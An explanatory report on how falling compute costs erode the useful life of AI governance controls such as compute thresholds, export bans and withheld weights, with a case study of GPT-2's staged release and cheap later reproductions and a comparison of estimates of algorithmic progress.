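# How the falling compute cost of AI capabilities limits the life of control measures

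## Why a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach, and for whom

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more of it can generally do more, and several kinds of control depend on large training runs being expensive. A law may impose duties on any model trained with more than a set number of operations. An export ban may keep the best chips out of a rival country. A company may keep a model's trained parameters to itself, assuming that few others could afford to build an equivalent. Each of these works only while the capability stays expensive. Better methods and cheaper chips lower its cost year after year, so the controls weaken even if nobody changes them.

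*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies this reasoning to a possible international ban on training runs above a compute threshold. As methods improve, training a dangerous model eventually takes fewer operations than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower it. Training the same model also takes fewer chips, until a small cluster that no inspector watches is enough. Once a single consumer graphics card is enough, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible, according to Barnett.

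How soon a given control reaches that state depends on what became cheaper, for whom, and whether the control relied on that particular expense.

### Operations, speed and price

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a measure of speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, completes about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand such chips complete about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period, and a hundred take 1,000 days to reach that total. A legal threshold in FLOP applies only to the number of operations performed, regardless of the speed or price of the machines.

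Improvements in hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, greatly reduce the cost of reaching a fixed capability. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks a related measure, the calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys in GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. This measure has improved even though individual chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective.

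The other cause of falling cost is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. On a graph of capability against training compute, an improvement shifts the rising line to the left. The name is a little misleading because it covers data as well as algorithms. In an opinion piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, one researcher argues that better training data, some of it generated by other models, may account for most of the gain.

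The cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The underlying figures, from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, are $1,112.6 and $4.6, a fall of about 240-fold. These are the lowest costs recorded in each year, so they reflect what a skilled team could achieve, and a typical team probably paid more.

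Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching an ImageNet target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to reach almost the same target fell only tenfold. The fall in dollar cost also reflected better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity. Cost was therefore almost no longer a barrier for someone on a fixed budget, while a threshold set in operations would have become ten times too high.

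### Margin and useful life

The margin, M, is the amount of resources a capability of concern now requires, divided by the amount an actor can obtain or a threshold leaves unregulated. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train and the law regulates only training runs of at least 10^25, the margin is 10. The control's useful life, T, is the time until the margin falls to one, when the control no longer keeps anyone from the capability.

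Suppose the margin shrinks by a constant factor g each year. After t years it is M divided by g^t. Setting that equal to one and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(M) / ln(g)

A tenfold margin that shrinks by a factor of three each year lasts about 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to chips. If requirements fall threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The language model GPT-3 provides a rough check. Training it cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

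A control measure's useful life grows with the logarithm of its starting margin, so a bigger margin adds less time than one might expect. If the margin shrinks threefold a year, raising it from 10 to 100 adds 2.1 years, and doubling it adds less than eight months. The rate of shrinkage matters more. If the margin shrinks ninefold a year when a regulator assumed threefold, the measure lasts half as long as planned.

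The formula also assumes that prices decline smoothly, but real prices can fall suddenly. On the AI Index figures, the cost of the ImageNet classifier fell nearly fourfold a year on average. A student with $100 to spend in 2017 faced a margin of about 11, for which the formula gives a wait of a year and nine months. But in the contest that Hernandez and Brown describe, the cost fell to $12.60 less than a year after the contest was announced.

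### Which causes count against which control

The factor g differs from one control to the next. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model the growth of usable compute as the product of three yearly factors: 2.8 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware, and about 3.6 for the rising spending of the largest developers. Researchers dispute how fast algorithms improve, but the first two values are good enough to show how g varies. The last row of the table adds an assumed budget that doubles each year.

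| What the control relies on | What enters g | Yearly factor g | Useful life of a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold in operations | Algorithms | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Expense, against an actor with a fixed budget | Algorithms and hardware prices | 3.9 | 1.7 years |
| Expense, against an actor whose budget doubles yearly | Algorithms, hardware prices and budget | 7.8 | 1.1 years |

Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run at the compute threshold, but only algorithmic progress brings a dangerous capability below it. A limit on how many chips anyone may hold without inspection is more vulnerable, because it counts chips and each new generation of chip does more work. A country under an export ban gains little from the falling price of the newest chips because it cannot buy them. The ban's margin still shrinks with algorithmic progress and with any chips the country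 manages to make, rent or smuggle.

The budget growth in g should be that of the actor trying to catch up. Leading developers have also been spending more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This growth doesn't shorten a follower's wait for a capability that already exists, but it probably means that the next capability will start with a larger margin.

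### The access effect and the performance effect

If costs are falling for everyone, it is not obvious that anyone catches up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) address this with a two-step model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for hardware price-performance. Algorithms then turn those operations into performance, p = f_a(b). An investment of i dollars therefore yields performance f_a(f_h(i)), which rises over time because both functions improve.

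As the compute cost of a given level of performance falls, more actors can afford to reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same amount of money also buys higher performance for every actor, including the richest, which they call the performance effect.

Their illustration has three actors: a large compute investor, a smaller company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X, perhaps to a more dangerous capability Y.

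An improvement that developers share can leave the leader's advantage over the others intact while bringing everyone closer to a dangerous capability, because the level needed for that capability is fixed. Knowing that the leading company is still two years ahead is therefore very little help in judging whether a small group can misuse a model.

To keep the illustration simple, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better efficiency, and that each has only the models it trains itself. They later relax all three assumptions. Spending has risen fastest among the leading companies, which widens their lead. These companies also keep some of their methods secret, and a few design their own chips, so others get those gains late or never.

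New algorithms may also have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs, the transformer that current systems use and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The innovations they tested, together with others from the literature, could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field between 2012 and 2023.

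If gains are smaller at smaller scales, g should fall as a capability gets cheaper. The last stretch, from a company's budget down to an individual's, would then take longer than the formula predicts with a rate measured on large models, which could extend a control measure's useful life. The size of the delay is hard to estimate, because the experiments used models of under 30 million parameters and the figures for large models are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude.

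The third simplification errs in the opposite direction. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief takes them, others can use the model without paying to train it. They pay only to run it, which costs far less. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs may run on a cluster of only a few. The margin therefore collapses at once, whatever the value of g.

### Whether the lead itself lasts

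Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders stay ahead except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more compute adds almost nothing. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up.

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that a language model developer whose spending grows exponentially at first pulls away from one with a fixed budget, but the gap later closes. They measure the gap in loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. In the scaling law they use, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss that training can still remove, so both developers eventually approach the lowest loss that training can reach. Their formula puts the widest gap a little over three years after the fixed budget was state of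 the art, or about ten years after with an older scaling law. They call the period when the leader has a large advantage a "governance window".

Several of the same researchers have since qualified the claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap must close on any measure with an upper bound, but show that it persists or grows on many unbounded measures. They imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The other wants the agent to take on ever longer tasks and will keep paying for the best model.

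For misuse, the relevant measure is often whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many developers with small budgets may eventually reach such levels, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving. Restrictions on compute would then delay these developers but not stop them permanently. Other dangers depend on relative performance, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how well it adapts to a live defender, so the leader's extra compute remains an advantage. This distinction seems right, and it means that one kind of dangerous model, such as one good at hacking, can pose both a threat that spreads to many developers and one that stays concentrated among those with the most compute.

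### What governments can do with the delay

Heim and Pilz call the time between when a leader discovers a capability and when many poorer groups reproduce it the "critical period". Expense is a useful barrier only during this period, and most of their advice concerns how to use that time.

Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of a few companies that invest heavily, so governments can begin by overseeing those companies. They can require them to test for such capabilities, report what they find and protect their models against theft. Early reports give everyone else time to prepare. The companies' stronger models can also help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before other people can exploit them with weaker models.

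Defence will not work everywhere. A model that is very good at predicting proteins may still not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse model. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest focusing on the physical inputs an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. They also advise governments to prepare ways to restrict the capability before it has spread, including tighter control of access to compute. They do not expect restraint by leading companies to be enough, because even if one judges a model uncontrollable and declines to deploy it, more and more groups will become able to build such a model as costs fall. A long pause might then require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even this would give governments full control.

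## GPT-2, a withheld model and the falling cost of reproducing it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the trained parameters, or weights, and released them nine months later. Training such a model cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $40 by March 2026.

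### Reasons and stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

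The company did not expect withholding the weights to be effective for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish it. But it expected the decision to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the AI community time to discuss the implications of such models.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI adopted staged release, a policy of releasing steadily larger versions, only in May. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). In the meantime, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements that barred them from passing the models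 on.

In May OpenAI judged that many actors could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, and it counted this in favour of release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size. Yet nobody had publicly released a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. The restriction now depended on every developer that could afford to train such a model choosing not to release it, as the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen with the larger versions of a similar model, GROVER.

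### The first public copy

That restraint failed the same month, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models trained it. They adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the withheld training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google donated the computing time.

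The team reported similar perplexity on most of the datasets they tried as evidence that the replica matched GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The match was approximate because OpenAI had not said exactly how it filtered its data, and the students had tried and failed to get details from the company.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also built a replica and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum* he admitted that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had let training and test data mix, which makes a model look better than it is. OpenAI therefore had to judge the threat from replicas without knowing how good they were.

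Gokaslan and colleagues argued that an overwhelming number of people could do what they had done, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They probably overstated how many people had $50,000 of computing time to spare, but one group willing to publish its weights was enough to make such a model public. The students also released their dataset, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes a surge of interest in it after chatbots became popular.

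The restriction had lasted six months, and the cost of training had not fallen in that time. The students' estimate of their cost was slightly above the later estimate for OpenAI's own run. The margin that mattered, as the previous section uses the term, was that of the best-funded group willing to publish, and with Google's donation it was already one or less.

### What OpenAI reported about misuse

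*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described how OpenAI looked for misuse. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and it consulted security experts. It divided potential attackers into people with little skill, people able to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones.

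On public forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Those involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. At the final release in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Tests by OpenAI's partners were less reassuring about the model's capabilities. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI treated the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full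 model.

This evidence doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm. Forum monitoring could reveal amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues considered well-funded groups the most likely to have the means and motive, and those groups are the hardest to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. After August, withholding the full model could have prevented very little, because OpenAI had released a version that was almost as persuasive and anyone could get the Brown replica.

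Looking back on the episode in 2024, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy when their severity is so hard to foresee (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor the technology more systematically.

### The cost after 2019

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who once ran Tesla's AI work, has since reproduced GPT-2 several times at falling cost. In Karpathy (2026), *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he estimates that the original training used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, or about $43,000 in total. He reconstructed this figure from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on the website Hugging Face. In 2024, 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* still gave only an hourly cost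 of $256, which matches 32 chips at $8 each. The Brown students' $50,000 is close enough to make Karpathy's estimate believable.

Karpathy first reproduced the full model in July 2024, using llm.c, his stripped-down training program. The full model has 1,558 million parameters, which some sources round up to 1.6 billion. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) reports Karpathy's warning that he had not perfectly tuned the program and that his evaluations were not comprehensive. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a small open-source system for training a chatbot from scratch. Willison reported that a model trained with it for 12 hours, on a machine renting for about $24 an hour, would slightly outperform GPT-2.

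Since January 2026 the project has kept a public record of the fastest runs. A run qualifies if its model beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests, including multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

| Date | Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost | Comparison with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $43,000 (estimated later) | – |
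| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | Google's cloud | Not stated | $50,000 | Similar perplexity on most datasets |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 GPUs | 24 | $672 | Same size, limited evaluations |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 12 | $288 | "Slightly outperforms" |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 3.04 | $73 | CORE 0.2585 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 2.02 | $48 | CORE 0.2571, average of seven runs |
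| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 1.65 | $40 | CORE 0.2626 |

The time in the last row is the latest record as of June listed in RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), and the score is the one Apidog gives for that record. The cost is calculated at $24 an hour. These are ordinary rental prices. According to nanochat, the two-hour run costs about $15 on spot instances, the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount.

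The rows are not strictly comparable because the tests differ. CORE scores are also noisy. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that three of the seven runs behind the record of 4 March scored below GPT-2. CORE also doesn't measure how persuasive a model's writing is, which was closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. The table shows the falling price of a model about as good as GPT-2 in general, but a model from a cheap run might still be worse than GPT-2 at writing fake news.

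From the first row to the last, the cost fell by a factor of about 1,090 in 7.1 years, or about 2.7 per year (1,090^(1/7.1)). Karpathy gets a yearly factor of about 2.5 using his $73 run. Starting from the students' $50,000 in August 2019 instead gives 3.0.

Someone with $1,000 to spend could not have afforded to train a model like GPT-2 until July 2024, and someone with $100 could not have done so until January 2026. But both could download one in August 2019. A forecast of their access based only on training costs would have been five to seven years too late, even if it had used the correct yearly rate of decline. It would have ignored the chance that someone with more money would publish the weights.

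### Cheaper machines or better methods

The cost fell about a thousandfold because the hourly price of the machines fell from $256 to $24, a factor of about 11, and the training time fell from 168 hours to 1.65, a factor of about 100. The second factor reflects both faster chips and better software and data. Separating these effects over the whole period would require the number of operations in OpenAI's original run, which Karpathy's estimate does not include.

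From July 2024 the split is clearer, because every later run in the table used eight H100s. Training time fell from 24 hours to 1.65 in 20 months, a factor of 14.5, while the hourly price fell only from $28 to $24. Nearly all the recent saving therefore came from software and data, which cut training time by a factor of about five a year. Between 2019 and July 2024, total cost fell much more slowly, by a factor of 2.2 a year. Part of the difference probably reflects a slow starting point, since llm.c was not fully tuned. Karpathy also borrowed many of nanochat's improvements from a volunteer contest to train a smaller model quickly.

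nanochat records what produced each gain in early 2026. Switching most of the arithmetic to a less precise number format, which the chips process faster, cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91, together with a slightly larger model that trained on less text for its size. Processing more text at each step brought it to 2.76. The largest gain came from a new dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, which cut the time to 2.02 hours after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. An automated AI research system then found a set of improvements on a smaller model that carried over to the full one and brought the time to 1.80 hours.

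Only some of these gains would weaken a legal threshold set in FLOP. Less precise arithmetic makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations. Better data lets a developer stop training sooner, which saves operations as well as money.

The volunteers' contest shows that such progress can be uneven. Entrants try to match the performance of the smallest GPT-2, the version OpenAI released first, as quickly as possible on a fixed machine with eight H100s. Karpathy's $20 reproduction of May 2024, which Willison described, was also of this version. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

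METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors in this contest between May 2024 and March 2026. It cautions that the records leave out ideas that failed, and that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Even at a much smaller scale, Karpathy found that some settings he had tuned on small models did not work on larger ones, and he advises testing every change at the target size.

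## How fast the compute requirement falls: the competing estimates

Recent estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed language-model capability range from about threefold to almost sixtyfold. A tenfold margin lasts about two years at the low end and seven months at the high end. Some of the disagreement comes from limited data, but much of it comes from researchers using "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

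### How researchers measure the rate

Each estimate compares equally good models from different dates. If the earlier model took C₁ operations to train, the later one took C₂, and t years passed between them, the yearly factor is

g = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

For example, if a capability took 10^25 operations at first and 10^24 eighteen months later, g is about 4.6. Many researchers instead give a halving time, the number of months it takes for the requirement to fall by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so a halving time of eight months gives a factor of 2.8.

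To estimate how fast the compute requirement falls, researchers have to decide when two models are equally good. They can compare loss, which mostly reflects pretraining (the initial training on large text collections), or scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so rates of decline based on them should be higher. Those rates may also be overestimates, because developers can tune newer models to the tests and test questions can leak into training data.

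The compute figures are also uncertain, because few leading developers publish them and outsiders usually have to estimate. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public compute estimates for the company's models have typically been too high.

Such errors matter most when the models being compared are close together in time. Suppose the first model to reach a score used three times the compute it needed, and an efficient model matched it six months later. That excess alone would multiply the estimated yearly factor by nine, because a threefold drop every six months is a ninefold drop every year.

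### Estimates up to 2023

Hernandez and Brown produced the best-known early estimate. They counted the operations needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 drew many researchers to neural networks. By 2019, a newer design needed 44 times fewer operations. The requirement had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year, halving every 16 months.

The result is solid because it rests on a direct count of operations, but it covers only one task and one level of accuracy. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was also far below the state of the art. The figure therefore shows how far the compute needed for an old capability had fallen, and it may not hold for language models.

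The standard reference for language models is a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues for Epoch AI. They collected 231 models and fitted equations relating each model's loss to its scale and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 5.3). *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses the central value of 2.8 for algorithmic progress.

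Ho and colleagues also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and training data, and the rest to new algorithms. This is compatible with fast algorithmic progress, because developers were increasing compute even faster.

The main weakness is that compute and algorithms improved together, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. Dozens of plausible equations gave a wide range of rates. The analysis also leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of new capabilities. Progress was also uneven, with the transformer design alone contributing almost two years' worth of average progress.

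### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, while early models score close to zero on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) addresses this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, which puts all the models on a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach.

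On this scale, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. That is roughly twice the 2024 rate, which makes sense because this measure includes post-training. The estimate depends on outsiders' figures for training compute, and a single capability number does not show differences between skills. For example, a model may catch up in mathematics long before it does in biology.

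An informal analysis published the same month gave a much higher estimate. One researcher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For every fifth point on the index, the researcher selected each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement for that score fell.

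The rates varied enormously:

| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26 |
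| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6 |

The median is 16-fold a year. The researcher also took a weighted mean of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement and giving the last three levels no weight. The result was 57-fold a year, often rounded to 60.

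The higher figure, a weighted mean of 57, depends heavily on a single level. At 45 points, the fitted requirement fell roughly 300-fold in under seven months, which extrapolates to an implausible 30,000-fold over a full year. Without that level, the mean drops to about 25. The median is the better summary because such outliers barely affect it.

A critic objected that some of the early models, especially xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Reducing the compute needed to match them would then be much easier than doing the same for an efficient model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researcher removed both models and got a weighted mean of 44 and an unchanged median of 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not responsible for the result.

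The dataset omits OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, because nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of its training compute. If o1 did use less, the compute needed to reach that level fell more slowly than the dataset suggests.

The researcher forecast that the compute requirement would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At the rates in that interval, a tenfold margin would last between about five months and more than three years. The critic's forecast implied that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold in a year. Both thought threefold was too low for benchmark performance, though the critic thought benchmarks exaggerate how fast the compute needed for real capabilities falls.

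### Prices for running a model

The cost of a capability includes inference, which means running the model, as well as training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

This decline has several causes. Companies may accept lower profits when competition increases, and chips get cheaper. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left algorithmic progress of about threefold a year.

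The result resembles the 2024 estimate for training, but it measures inference prices. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for much longer, which may save nothing on training. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model is cheap to run, but the large one must be trained first. A fall in inference prices is therefore weak evidence of when a dangerous model will drop below a threshold measured in training operations. It matters much more for restrictions that depend on few people being able to afford to use a model.

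Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Developers train them to write out long chains of intermediate steps, which moves part of the compute needed for a good answer from training to inference. A newer model may match an older one with far less training compute but use more compute for each answer. That extra compute may not matter to someone who wants to misuse a model only once, but it could make the newer model more expensive overall for a company that wants millions of answers.

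Hardware prices are easier to measure. Cost-effectiveness rose 37-fold between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its GB300, or about 1.5-fold a year over nine years. *Meek Models* assumes 1.4-fold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. This hardware trend shortens the life of a tenfold margin by about half a year if algorithms improve threefold a year, but by only about one month if they improve 16-fold. The dispute over algorithms therefore matters far more than any remaining uncertainty about chip prices.

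### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Researchers can observe it directly by waiting for models trained with less compute to reach the same score. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in efficiency for the largest and most capable models at the time they are built. To measure it, researchers estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. Nobody trains that model with the old methods, so researchers use them to train smaller models and extrapolate.

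Catch-up may be faster for several reasons. Once a strong model exists, others can train on its outputs. Its existence also proves the capability is possible, which encourages competitors to invest. The leader may publish useful methods, and followers can avoid its mistakes and wasted compute.

However, frontier progress isn't necessarily slow. If the returns to extra compute diminish rapidly, matching a new model with old methods would take a huge amount of compute, so the calculated efficiency gain would be large.

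A regulator who wants to know how long a restriction will keep an existing capability from others should use catch-up progress. The 2024 rate would probably overstate the restriction's useful life because it leaves out post-training and distillation. If the capability doesn't exist yet, the regulator also needs frontier progress and spending growth to estimate when it will first appear and how much compute it will require. Catch-up progress then determines how quickly that requirement falls.

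How long a restriction lasts also depends on how efficiently the leader's first model used compute. A wasteful model gives the restriction a large initial margin that shrinks fast, while an efficient one gives a smaller margin that lasts longer than its size suggests. A single average rate of decline would be misleading in both cases.

The next table shows what each training estimate implies for a tenfold margin in operations.

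| Estimate | Measure of capability | Yearly factor | Useful life of a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Catch-up analysis, median | Ten-benchmark index | 16 | 10 months |
| Catch-up analysis, weighted mean | Ten-benchmark index | 57 | 7 months |

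For recent language models, the compute needed to reach a given benchmark performance seems most likely to fall by a factor of 6 to 20 a year. The 2024 estimate leaves out too much, and the weighted mean depends too heavily on one level. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last 9 to 15 months. It would last longer if benchmarks overstate progress on the dangerous capability, or if the follower can't distil from a stronger model.

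### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates are based on the assumption that an improvement saves everyone the same proportion of compute. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that it doesn't, because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as the target became harder.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that with an old method, the part of the loss that training can still remove is A·C^(−α), where C is training compute, and with a new method it is B·C^(−β). Setting the old method's loss equal to the new one's gives the compute the old method would need. Dividing that by C gives the saving

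G(C) = k · C^(β/α − 1)

where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every scale. If β is larger than α, the saving grows with compute, so large developers benefit more.

At small scales, *On the Origin* could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate. It could account for 6,930-fold after extrapolating its scaling experiments to large models, and most of that came from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Over the 11 years to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, and a 100-fold gain to about 1.5. A tenfold compute margin lasts two and a half years at the first rate and five and a half at the second.

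Relying on the slower rate would be risky for a control aimed at individuals or small groups. The experiments cover pretraining methods only up to 2023, and small models have since improved quickly on benchmarks. In the catch-up analysis, the 25-point line began with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and an important later point on it was EXAONE 4.0, which has only 1.2 billion parameters. Small models can gain from distillation and better data even if they gain little from a new architecture. But if most of their gains come from distillation, they depend on someone training a larger model and making its outputs available.

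*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers what scale-dependence means for a different problem, the possibility of a software intelligence explosion. In this hypothetical process, AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing many more chips. Some researchers argue that past rates of algorithmic progress overstate the likelihood of such an explosion, because they include gains that appeared only because developers kept increasing compute, which would stay nearly constant during the explosion.

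Davidson accepts the argument but thinks its effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure progress. He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

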